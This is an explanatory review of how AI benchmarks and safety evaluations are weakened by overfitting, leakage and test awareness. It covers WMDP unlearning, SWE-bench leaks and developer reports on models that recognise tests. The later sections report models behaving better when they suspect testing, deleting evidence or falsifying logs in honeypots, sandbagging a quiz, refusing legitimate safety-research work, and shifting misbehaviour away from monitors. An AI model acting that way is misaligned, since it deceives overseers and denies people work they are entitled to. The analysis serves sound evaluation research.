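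Publishing questions about how to build weapons would be dangerous, so the experts wrote questions about related knowledge, such as an earlier stage of the same research, a neighbouring topic, or one component of an attack. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team deleted any they judged sensitive. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. A release gate would therefore depend on low scores being trustworthy.

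Since its release, WMDP has been both a measure of dangerous knowledge and a target for methods for removing that knowledge. Li and colleagues introduced one such method alongside it, which they called CUT and later papers call RMU.

The method works on activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers prompt the model to act as a novice in a subject such as bioterrorism, then as an expert, and subtract the expert activations from the novice ones to get a direction, h, that roughly represents not knowing the subject. They then retrain the model. On dangerous text x, they minimise ‖new(x) − (old(x) + c·h)‖², which pushes the new model's activations away from the old ones and towards the novice's, by a distance that c sets. On harmless text, they minimise ‖new(x) − old(x)‖², which keeps its activations close to the old ones. The training objective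 is the sum of the two quantities, with a weight α on the second that sets how strongly the training protects general ability.

Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The table shows results for two openly available models. It includes MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, to check for side effects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
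| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after removal | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after removal | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Three earlier methods left far more of the biology knowledge in place or did much more damage to the model. Li and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge was only hidden. They trained simple detectors to read the right answer from the model's activations, and these did little better than guessing. They also ran an automated attack, though on only one question from each subject. It quickly got answers out of the original Yi-34B but only gibberish out of the altered one.

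Finally, Li and colleagues tested the altered models on 122 biology questions they had withheld from publication as too sensitive. Scores fell much as they had on the public questions, which the researchers take as evidence that WMDP is a reasonable stand-in for more dangerous knowledge.

The private questions are a useful held-out test, but a weak one for this purpose, because the same project wrote them in the same format as the public ones. The team also did not choose its dangerous text independently of the questions. For biology, it used the research papers from which the experts had written them. Li and colleagues deliberately avoided using the questions themselves because they wanted a method that would generalise. But in the report's terms this is training on the test distribution, and a low score shows mainly that the method works on the topics those papers cover.

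### Methods that fit the questions

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 72 papers from 2024 on unlearning and found that 82% judged success with one set of questions that the model should no longer answer and another that it should still answer. Several relied on WMDP alone, despite the WMDP paper's warning that this "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning".

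Thaker and colleagues then made small, harmless changes to the questions. In one experiment, they took general knowledge questions that a model should still be able to answer and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes Covid-19. This generally made the questions easier for the original Zephyr-7B, but the accuracy of the version that had been through RMU fell by about 28 points, to near chance. A variant of RMU with extra training against attacks did even worse. The altered model seems to have learned to break down when certain words appear, which produces a low score on WMDP whether or not the knowledge is gone.

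Thaker and colleagues found a clearer case of overfitting in the first version of the ECO paper. ECO does not change the model. It uses a classifier to detect dangerous questions and garbles them before they reach the model. The paper claimed the best results on several benchmarks, but the classifier had been trained on the test questions instead of the separate text that WMDP supplies for removing dangerous knowledge. The software that runs these tests automatically adds a line before each question naming its topic. The harmless topics often included the word "college" and the dangerous ones never did, so the classifier had learned to look for that word. Without the line, it sorted only 37% of questions correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin.

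To see how much a more careful classifier could achieve, they trained one on half of the questions and tested it on the rest. Used as a filter, it lowered the biology score to 31.7%, almost the same as the 31.2% they list for RMU, without hurting performance on college biology. It did much worse than RMU on cybersecurity. When they trained the classifier on WMDP's removal text instead, it could not tell dangerous questions from harmless ones, because research articles look nothing like multiple-choice questions. So a filter that removes no knowledge can match an unlearning method on the biology score, and much of its success comes from having seen how the test is written.

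TOFU, another popular benchmark, is even easier to satisfy. The model must forget some invented authors while remembering others, and every question or answer contains the author's full name. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches for the names to forget and replaces the answer with an apology. It was right at least 99.7% of the time on questions about both groups of authors. Such a filter might be useful in practice, but its score doesn't show whether the model has forgotten anyone.

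All of this can happen without bad faith. A filter is a legitimate safeguard, and its developers need examples of what to block. If a benchmark doesn't provide separate, realistic examples, the test questions are the obvious place to look.

### Removed or only hidden

A score on a set of questions cannot show whether a model has lost knowledge or only stopped showing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a strict definition, under which a model has lost a fact only if its weights (the numerical settings that training adjusts) would have been the same, apart from random variation, had the fact been different. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the weights would have been predictably different had it dated from 1949, they still contain some information about the date.

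Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning methods remove facts from a model's weights. They used facts that can't be worked out from one another, retrained the model on some of them after unlearning, and tested it on the rest. Any of the remaining facts that the model could then recall must have been in the weights all along. Across all the methods they tried, including RMU, they recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy whenever the method had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

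The 88% figure includes lucky guesses. If a model originally scored 65% on questions with four options, 88% of that accuracy would be about 57%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the model would have recovered roughly 80% of its original advantage over chance, and by either measure most of the knowledge was still there.

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) tested RMU and one other method and also found that the information remained in the models and that their general abilities had suffered. Deeb and Roger explain that Li and colleagues' detectors missed this information because such detectors read a model's activations on a given question and aren't powerful enough to find everything the weights contain. *K-Bench* (2026) makes a related criticism of all methods that alter weights, which is that they rest on the assumption that answers to a held-out set of questions are enough to show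 what knowledge remains.

How much this matters depends on who has the weights. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for companies that keep their models on their own servers, and they acknowledge that it doesn't stop people from restoring the knowledge in a model that anyone can download. On a company's servers, hiding the knowledge might be enough if no user can reach it. But the argument for unlearning was that even a user who jailbroke the model would find nothing, which is true only if the knowledge has been removed.

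Deeb and Roger found that unlearning removes knowledge more completely when researchers have just taught it to the model for the test than when the model learned it in its original training. TOFU tests the removal of newly taught facts about fictional writers, so a method may look more thorough on TOFU than it would on real dangerous knowledge.

### Leaving the knowledge out of training

An alternative is to keep the dangerous material out of the model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable settings) from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. The models differed only in whether they learned from the full collection of text or a filtered one. An AI model listed suspicious terms from WMDP's biology removal papers, and the filter flagged documents containing at least two of them. The strictest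 version removed every flagged document, 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. In a gentler version, a trained classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

Before comparing the models, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They had trained their unfiltered model only until it scored 50%, so on the original benchmark it would have looked hardly better than that strategy. They therefore made two stricter versions. One has 868 questions and leaves out any that three other AI models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and scores each possible answer separately, so that the model cannot compare them.

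The filtered models scored at chance on the version without visible options and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. On the multiple-choice version, they did better than the unfiltered model but worse than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text. The filtered models were more durable, withstanding up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added afterwards could. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores.

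The 46% figure also casts doubt on the earlier removal results. A model that had lost only its knowledge of dangerous biology might well score well above 25% by favoring long answers, which tend to be right. After removal, Zephyr-7B scored 29.3%. This seems to reflect disrupted responses to this kind of biology question more than missing knowledge, which agrees with what happened when Thaker and colleagues inserted "SARS-CoV-2". It isn't proof, since a small model may never have learned to favor long answers, and O'Brien and colleagues may have used a different edition of the questions.

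In another experiment, they trained models on thousands of biology documents that an AI model had deliberately filled with errors. They expected scores to fall further, but the filtered models' scores often rose. Since false documents cannot teach true facts, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biology vocabulary, which helped them guess. A higher score on this benchmark can therefore come from something other than knowledge, even on the stricter versions.

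The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences held against every attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried. The list of terms, the benchmark and an extra test of 1,000 questions that they wrote are all based on WMDP and its removal papers. If those papers miss a route to a biological weapon, the filter may leave information about it in the training data, and the tests will not detect this.

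Later work supports the finding about durability. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites 2026 experiments on language models in which undoing data filtering took orders of magnitude more computation than undoing other safeguards. In one of them, Rathi and Radford tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in the larger ones. Developers of biological models such as Evo 2, which learns from genomes, also use filtering as a safeguard, but its durability in those models was still an open question.

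### Two capability benchmarks

Ordinary capability benchmarks have the same problems, and the evidence is sometimes clearer because high scores help sell models and competitors examine the scores closely.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. Meta had also submitted a different, experimental version, tuned for conversation, to LMArena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. That version ranked second. The public version ranked outside the top 30 when LMArena added it. LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what it expected from developers, and it tightened the policy.

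No questions leaked in this case. If voters like long and friendly answers, a developer can climb the ranking without leaked questions by training for length and friendliness, as with the earlier automatic grader that rewards long answers. Outsiders could measure the gain because they had both versions and could run the same test on each. If a developer tested one version and shipped another, a release gate would need the same comparison.

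SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software faults from open-source projects. A model gets a description of a fault and the unfixed code, and writes a fix that must pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI helped create the set in 2024 and tracks progress on it as part of its Preparedness Framework. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explains why it stopped reporting the score. The best result had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test.

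At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole set. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working solutions. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. A model that solved every problem except the faulty ones would score about 84%, only slightly above the record at the time.

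GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem description did not require. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the software had gained this setting in a later version, which suggests that the model had learned about the fix in training. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the field had gained in six months.

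OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per problem, to test whether they could recall details they had not been given. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem description for at least some problems. Because GPT-5 had the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed them, and people read the clearest cases.

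Leaked fixes raise the score, and tests that reject good solutions lower it. These errors can hide each other, because a model that has seen the original fix can pass a faulty test that would reject a good solution from a programmer who hasn't seen it.

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, where the same kind of questioning found rarer and milder leaks. Within eight months the best pass rate on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, and OpenAI did a similar audit of it. Models got much better at programming in this period, so the rise isn't itself evidence of overfitting, but a replacement benchmark evidently doesn't stay informative for long.

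### What outsiders can establish without the training data

An outside auditor can show that a model's score does not hold when the test questions are changed. Golchin and Wetter showed this by rewording requests, and Thaker and colleagues by changing one wrong answer choice. Flaws in the test itself are even easier to establish. Anyone can count duplicate questions or check how well always picking the longest answer scores, and the result applies to every model that takes the test.

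Leaks of benchmark answers into training data are harder to audit. A model that recites a fix word for word has almost certainly seen it. Failure to recite the fix is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen it, since a better question might have brought it out, and a model can benefit from having seen an answer without being able to repeat it. Recitation also doesn't show how the fix got into the training data. The fixes in SWE-bench Verified are part of public software, so a model could have learned them from the code itself even if its developer had removed every copy of the benchmark.

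An auditor who finds a leak still doesn't know how many points it added to the score. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. But widely discussed faults may be both more likely to appear in the training data and easier to fix, so the leak may not explain the whole difference.

Membership tests estimate whether a given text was in a model's training data, so they can help detect leaks. Deeb and Roger point out that these tests don't show whether a model has dangerous knowledge, because the model can learn the same fact from many other texts.

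A better approach is to write new questions and compare scores. Suppose a model gets 80% on a public set of 500 questions and 70% on 200 new questions of the same kind. With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of about seven points, so the ten-point gap is probably real. But the new questions may be harder. To check, the auditor can give both sets to an older model that finished training before the public set appeared. If the older model also scores ten points lower on the new questions, they are harder. If it scores the same on both sets, the newer model has benefited from the public set being known. The older model has to be good enough at the subject for a drop to show, which is a problem in fields where models have improved quickly.

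Even then, the cause is uncertain. The developer might have trained on leaked items, trained on thousands of similar ones, or picked whichever of 20 versions had the best public score. Any of these could produce the same ten points, and each needs a different remedy.

O'Brien and colleagues could identify what caused their results because they controlled all of their models' training data and trained a second model that differed only in the filtered text. Thaker and colleagues call this kind of comparison the gold standard for unlearning, but note that it is usually impractical because outsiders rarely have the training data and retraining costs too much. For a commercial model, the nearest equivalent is for the developer to search its training data for the test items and review how it used the scores.

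## What developers have disclosed about their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI can inspect their own training in ways outsiders cannot. Both have published findings about several of their models in system cards and later research posts, including some about training that may have weakened the companies' own safety tests.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored more than 50% better than the previous best model, Claude Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's main measure of misaligned behaviour. According to the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, this measure comes from more than 600 scenarios run by Anthropic's automated auditor, the in-house counterpart of Petri.

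In about 13% of the auditor's transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected because it suspected a test or a trick. In one conversation, a simulated user kept switching between strong, opposite political opinions. Sonnet 4.5 replied that people don't change their minds like that and that it thought the user was testing it. In another scenario it rightly found the set-up odd, but partly because it was working without a human and could edit configuration files, which is weak evidence of a test because both are fairly common in real use.

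The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research tested versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, and Anthropic published their findings in the model's system card. AISI found that Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test, unprompted, in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. But when AISI asked the models directly whether a scenario was a test or real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as its predecessors. It seems to have become more likely to consider whether it is being tested, but not much better at telling tests from real use.

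In Apollo's tests, Sonnet 4.5 unambiguously referred to being tested in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5 never engaged in strategic deception, while the comparison models did so in up to 12% of cases, depending on the task. Apollo could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested explained part of this difference, because in at least some cases the model was more honest when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test.

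### Suppressing the awareness

Models rarely do anything harmful after writing that they are in a test, but a model may suspect a test without writing that it does. To look for this, Anthropic used a tool that separates Sonnet 4.5's activations into many components, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of text. Between an early version of the model and the final one, components for fake, fictional or machine-generated text were among those that strengthened most on misalignment tests.

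The researchers then tried to make the model treat the tests as real. They chose 14 directions in its activations that seemed connected with awareness of being tested. Ten were components of the kind just described. The other four came from pairs of prompts, for instance by subtracting the activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on "The following is a fictional scenario". While the model took a test, they pushed its activations against one of these directions.

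Their main test set was 100 honeypots generated by Anthropic, which describes them as coming from a distribution "very similar" to one it used in training. The table compares this set with two others.

| Test set | Runs in which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misbehaviour, unaltered model | Most misbehaviour with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots similar to training scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
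| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, pushing the model's activations along each of the 14 directions reduced its remarks about testing, but only some directions produced misbehaviour, mostly in 1% to 5% of runs. Pushing along ten randomly chosen components produced no misbehaviour, so the results aren't just an effect of disturbing the activations.

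In one scenario, the model works for a company that has been sharing its own trade techniques with students, and a maintenance window lets the model delete the evidence without leaving a record. The unaltered model refused without mentioning a test. When its awareness of being tested was suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that awareness can shape behaviour even when the model doesn't write it down. Anthropic says the suppression may instead have impaired the model's reasoning, noting that the altered model said nothing about whether to delete the files.

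Sonnet 4 had misbehaved on about 11% of the same kind of honeypots. Taken at face value, suppressing awareness closed about three quarters or more of the gap between the two models on this set. It closed only a small part of the gap on research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of runs. Awareness seems to account for much of the improvement on the tests most like the training scenarios, but little of it elsewhere.

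With 100 honeypots, 9% and 11% are statistically indistinguishable, so the honeypot results alone can't show that Sonnet 4.5 would behave better than Sonnet 4 if it believed the scenarios were real. Picking the worst of 14 directions exaggerates the effect somewhat, because which direction is worst depends partly on chance. But the suppression may have left some awareness of being tested, which would make the effect look too small.

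Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested accounts for some but not all of its improvement. The final model did not behave worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1 in any of Anthropic's experiments. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness in an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, that version sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots, which suggests that later training also brought real improvements.

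The misbehaviour mostly consisted of going along with bad instructions or leading scenarios. In a simulated mine whose toxic runoff was poisoning nearby villages, the unaltered model called the situation a test and declined to take part. With one direction suppressed, it treated the poisonings as an acceptable consequence of production. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers, and suspects that recognising a test reminds it of its ethical principles. Transformer stressed in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* that the results do not suggest the model is secretly misaligned. But if the model needs that reminder and only tests provide it, the model could pass a release test and still behave badly after release.

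Anthropic nevertheless called Sonnet 4.5 very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet released. It pointed out that many of its less obvious tests had not made the model suspicious, and that the model had behaved much the same in tests as in trials by staff and outside users. During those trials, it ran an automatic monitor on about 10% of the model's actions in Claude Code, a programming tool, and found no increase in worrying behaviour. This is useful evidence about everyday programming, but much weaker evidence about the extreme situations that the honeypots imitate, which staff writing software would rarely meet.

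### Did the look-alike training cause it?

In the system card, Anthropic said it expected the awareness to be connected to its safety training, though it did not claim to know the source. That training had expanded to cover behaviours broadly similar to some of those Anthropic tested. When Anthropic searched transcripts from the later stages of training, it found similar remarks, largely in environments about high-stakes dilemmas. In one transcript, the model wrote that it seemed to face a decision point "designed to test my alignment".

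Kutasov and colleagues later named Sonnet 4.5 as one of the two released models trained on the look-alikes, and this training probably caused the awareness. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, mentions this danger in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, giving the example of a developer that generates training scenarios and tests by the same process.

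A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, comes close to being a test of this reading. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that it removed the kinds of training data and environments it suspected of causing awareness, including the look-alikes, and added nothing to discourage awareness directly.

The change seemed at first to reduce how often the model mentioned being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 on scenarios in which an AI research assistant could sabotage safety research. Without written reasoning, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. With reasoning, the figures were 17.1% and 36.3%. But according to Anthropic, the rate kept rising as training continued, and the finished model talked about tests roughly as often as Sonnet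 4.5 did.

This favours the second reading, that awareness would have appeared anyway. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker who worked on the anti-scheming study cites the Opus 4.5 result as a sign that awareness emerges in training generally, not only through badly designed environments. Anthropic suggests a more specific cause. It had trained Opus 4.5 to think harder about why a user might be asking something, and an odd request might be a test.

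Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a later model, also reports signs of test awareness. The model voiced awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and its internal representations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use. If Anthropic has not resumed using the look-alikes, they can't have directly caused this increase.

Anthropic says that the early training of Opus 4.5 included reasoning text written by previous models. If some of that text came from Sonnet 4.5, it could have passed on that model's tendency to mention that it might be in a test, even after the honeypots were removed. Nobody has published evidence on this, but the possibility means that Opus 4.5 is not a clean comparison.

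Opus 4.5's behaviour also depended less on awareness of being tested than Sonnet 4.5's did. When Anthropic repeated the suppression experiments on Opus 4.5, the model talked less about tests, but misbehaviour rose only slightly and in few settings. Anthropic judged the effect on behaviour noticeably weaker than in Sonnet 4.5, but warned that it had used somewhat different directions and tests. This difference is the best reason to think that the look-alike training did some harm, because the training may have made good behaviour depend more on noticing a test, even if the noticing itself had other causes.

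The evidence therefore fits a mixture of the two readings better than either alone. These companies could settle the matter with an experiment that is fairly cheap by their standards. They would train two copies of a model that differ only in the look-alike scenarios, then compare how often each copy mentions tests and how much suppression changes its behavior.

### Where the suspicion comes from in a test

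AISI tried to reduce the model's awareness of being tested by making its tests more realistic. It had found that the open-source version of Petri, Anthropic's auditing program, often gave the model implausible tools or fake-looking results. Its researchers therefore studied how Claude Code communicates with Anthropic's servers and built a close imitation for the model to work in.

Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion raised by the environment, such as by odd tools or unnatural users, from suspicion raised by the task. To isolate the first, they took summaries of ordinary jobs that AISI staff had given Claude Code and ran them through the imitation. They then showed models a real transcript and an imitated one and asked which came from a test. The best model was right only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. On the sabotage scenarios, however, the models could pick out the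 tests, and they often said this was because the situation was unusually sensitive and the stakes unusually high.

The researchers point out that a realistic task can make a model suspicious without invalidating the test. If Anthropic did ask a model to redesign its successor's values, the model might well wonder whether the request was a test, as it does in the simulation, so its behaviour in the two cases could be similar. That argument applies only to situations that occur in real use about as the test depicts them, which excludes a blackmail plot that no real office would produce.

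UK AISI found no sabotage of research by any of the four models it tested, which included GPT-5. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did often refuse to help with safety research, for instance when the work would reduce a model's independence. AISI's staff also saw two such refusals outside the tests. In one, Sonnet 4.5 refused to format text for their study because the research involved deception. Two incidents are limited evidence, but they show that at least some of the caution in the tests carried over into real work. AISI's summary, *Investigating models for misalignment*, adds that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success, which AISI's method might not catch.

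### OpenAI's o3 and reasoning about the grader

If awareness comes from training in general, it should also appear in a model that has had no safety training. OpenAI looked at such a model in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published in March 2026. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor its work when the scenario doesn't mention grading or monitoring.

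Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness. A model that follows an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, whether it thinks it is in a test or in real use. A model can also misjudge what the grader rewards, for example by realising that it is in a safety test but wrongly concluding that the test rewards obedience to a dangerous instruction.

The researchers examined versions of o3 from a long period of reinforcement learning aimed only at improving its capabilities. On alignment tests, the share of cases in which the model explicitly remarked that the scenario was a test of alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not yet trained it on anything like those tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming more broadly rose on both kinds of test. As with Sonnet 4.5, the model did not become significantly better at telling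 tests from real use when asked.

In a test called Log Falsification, where the model is under pressure to doctor a record of measurements, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not appear to explain the increase. The incentives in the scenario mattered more. In another test, talk of evaluation grew considerably during training when the model found out that a high score on a quiz would stop its deployment, but not when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would stop it.

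The most natural explanation is that thinking about the grader helps a model score well. If a programming task has both visible and hidden checks, a model that considers what the hidden ones might contain will pass more of them, and training will reinforce that behavior. A developer can therefore teach a model to think about tests without training it on any safety test.

### What alignment training did to it

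OpenAI then compared the late version from this stretch of training with the released o3, which had also gone through alignment training. In Log Falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and falsified logs or similar misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the Impossible Coding Task, which gives the model an unsolvable software problem and checks whether it claims to have solved it, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the quiz that rewards deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%.

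Even the good result has two possible explanations, and OpenAI says it can't yet tell which is right. The model may have learned to keep honest logs for honest reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing about the grader. OpenAI also notes that metagaming helps a model in alignment training, because the model can get through by adjusting its guess about what earns a reward. This is the same concern as with look-alike training, except that the model already has the habit when alignment training begins.

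When the researchers pushed o3's activations away from the idea of being in a test, the model sometimes behaved worse and sometimes better. In some tests, pushing them either toward or away from that idea removed the misbehaviour. The researchers concluded that o3 probably does not divide situations into tests and real use. Anthropic's method for estimating how much test awareness affects behaviour may therefore not work on another company's models.

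Even counting metagaming is difficult. As training went on, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever or whatever was grading it, and the researchers noticed only after a lot of manual reading. An automatic search for words like "test" or "evaluation" would have missed these remarks and given a lower rate.

In real use, OpenAI found metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its programming tool Codex and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These rates include only cases that an automatic system flagged and people then confirmed, so the true rates could be higher. The company couldn't compare the two rates because they came from different models.

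OpenAI also warns about how it makes its tests. When a monitor detects a model misbehaving in deployment, the company can turn the incident into an evaluation and improve later models until they pass. This is sensible, but it selects for misbehaviour that the monitor doesn't detect.

Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times in a month and the monitor catches 60. The company builds tests from those 60 and trains the model until 95% of that kind of misbehaviour disappears. The monitor now catches three incidents, which looks like a twentyfold improvement. If the training had no effect on the other 40, the true total has fallen only from 100 to 43, and the monitor misses 40 of those. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, but a model that reasons about monitoring could make matters worse by moving its misbehaviour to where it expects no monitor.

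In a footnote, OpenAI says it has become significantly more cautious about overfitting since it first wrote about tests built from real traffic, though it still considers them worth running. One precaution would be to judge the improvement with a monitor that was not used to find the incidents.

### Reasoning that reached the grader by accident

All of this evidence depends on developers reading the chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers, to find out whether the model suspected a test, planned to underperform or meant to deceive. This check is useful as long as training doesn't shape the text. In reinforcement learning, therefore, the grader should see only the model's actions and answer. If it also penalizes reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to leave such reasoning out of the text without changing its behavior.

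Anthropic stated in the Opus 4.5 card that reinforcement learning for Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had included no rewards or penalties based on the content of the models' reasoning. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic reported in a risk update for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, that a technical error had exposed its reasoning to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes. The error had gone unnoticed for a long time and had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

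Redwood counts two other cases. A separate error in training Opus 4.6 exposed the model's reasoning to the grader in less than 0.01% of samples, but these came near the end of training, when they may have had more influence. Claude Opus 4's reasoning seems to have been exposed because Anthropic had not decided whether to keep it from the grader.

These cases have the same effect as leakage, although they did not involve test items. The company trained by mistake on a measure it had meant to hold back, and did not realize this for some time. Afterwards, a clean chain of thought could come from a model with no problematic reasoning or from one that had learned to leave such reasoning out.

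Nobody has shown how much damage the exposure did. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write down less of their thinking than OpenAI's, but he doubts that the accidents are the main cause. He suspects that ordinary training on answers also shapes the reasoning, because these models don't strongly separate the two and sometimes think in the answer. Redwood also accepts that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning in its risk reports, so the errors did not undermine the company's main safety claims at the time.

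Redwood mostly criticizes the process. It estimates that checking 100 random examples of what the grader saw would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of examples show the fault, the chance that none of 100 random examples would show it is about 0.02%. But the checker would have had to know that exposed reasoning was a fault, and Redwood thinks miscommunication may have been part of the problem.

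A small sample would probably miss the smaller error. At a rate of 0.01%, a sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of including even one case, and a company would need a sample of about 30,000 to have a 95% chance. For such cases, Redwood suggests an automatic method in which a program changes only the reasoning in a recorded training run and checks whether the grade changes. If it does, the grader can see the reasoning. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process would take one person a couple of weeks.

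### How much an alignment assessment is worth

An alignment assessment is the developer's overall judgement of how a model tends to behave, based on audits, honeypots, internal measurements and reports from use. Redwood cites the reasoning errors to argue that these assessments become untrustworthy if a company can't be sure which properties its training has optimised. It also gives the example of a developer that penalises every case of cheating it finds in training. The model may learn to cheat in ways the developer is less likely to find, and the developer will then find less cheating in its next assessment.

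In a post on the Alignment Forum, Pan makes a related objection to the Sonnet 4.5 assessment, arguing that the model's awareness seems to make it look better behaved than it otherwise would. Anthropic's own experiments support this for its honeypots, much less for research sabotage, and not at all for financial crimes.

The objection is strongest against assessments that rest on one kind of evidence. Anthropic's assessment of Sonnet 4.5 combined several kinds, and the company published the experiment that most weakened its own headline result. It has since tested its audits directly. In a January 2026 post on the Anthropic Alignment Science blog, researchers described training models to sabotage the company openly, then checking whether its pre-release audits would catch them. The audits caught an overt saboteur, but this doesn't show that they would catch a model that hides its intentions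 when it suspects an audit, which is the case that worries Redwood.

Developers must also decide which of their measurements to believe. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a post on LessWrong, Anthropic noticed that Claude Opus 4.8 voiced awareness of being tested more than recent models did, while Petri's results suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that Petri's results were wrong and may have had good grounds, but readers have to take this on trust. The company rated the overall alignment risk as very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview.

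### What the disclosures leave open

When a developer admits that its training touched a test, the admission is strong evidence because it lowers the value of the developer's own results. A statement that training did not touch a test is weaker evidence because it depends on how thoroughly the company checked, and the exposure of reasoning persisted through three models before anyone noticed.

Anthropic's phrase "very similar" doesn't specify how many look-alike scenarios Sonnet 4.5 was trained on, how late in training they were used, or whether the same program wrote the scenarios and the tests. If developers reported the overlap for each test, readers could discount results from the tests most like the training data and give full weight to the others.

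Readers would also need to know how the scores influenced development. Anthropic says that more of its refusal tests now run throughout training, so that staff can watch trends and "intervene as needed". This helps to catch problems early, but repeated use of the same tests also makes their results less reliable. The number of interventions based on each test would allow a rough estimate of this effect. On the simplest of these tests, direct requests that break Anthropic's rules, Sonnet 4.5 responded safely 99.29% of the time. Anthropic describes such tests as nearly saturated and useful mainly for noticing if a model gets worse.

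OpenAI could likewise publish how many of its tests came from deployment incidents and how newer models score on those tests compared with the rest. Much higher scores on the incident-based tests would be a sign of overfitting.

Comparisons between companies are harder to interpret when evaluators can't see every model's reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly better than GPT-5 in an audit that used models from several developers as auditors and judges. Anthropic cautioned that it generally couldn't see other companies' reasoning text, so it didn't know how much test awareness had affected the comparison. AISI had the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5, and recorded that GPT-5 mentioned being tested in 0% of cases. GPT-5 may never have suspected a test, or it may have said so in reasoning that AISI couldn't see. A company that discloses more can therefore look worse, which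 gives its competitors little reason to do the same.

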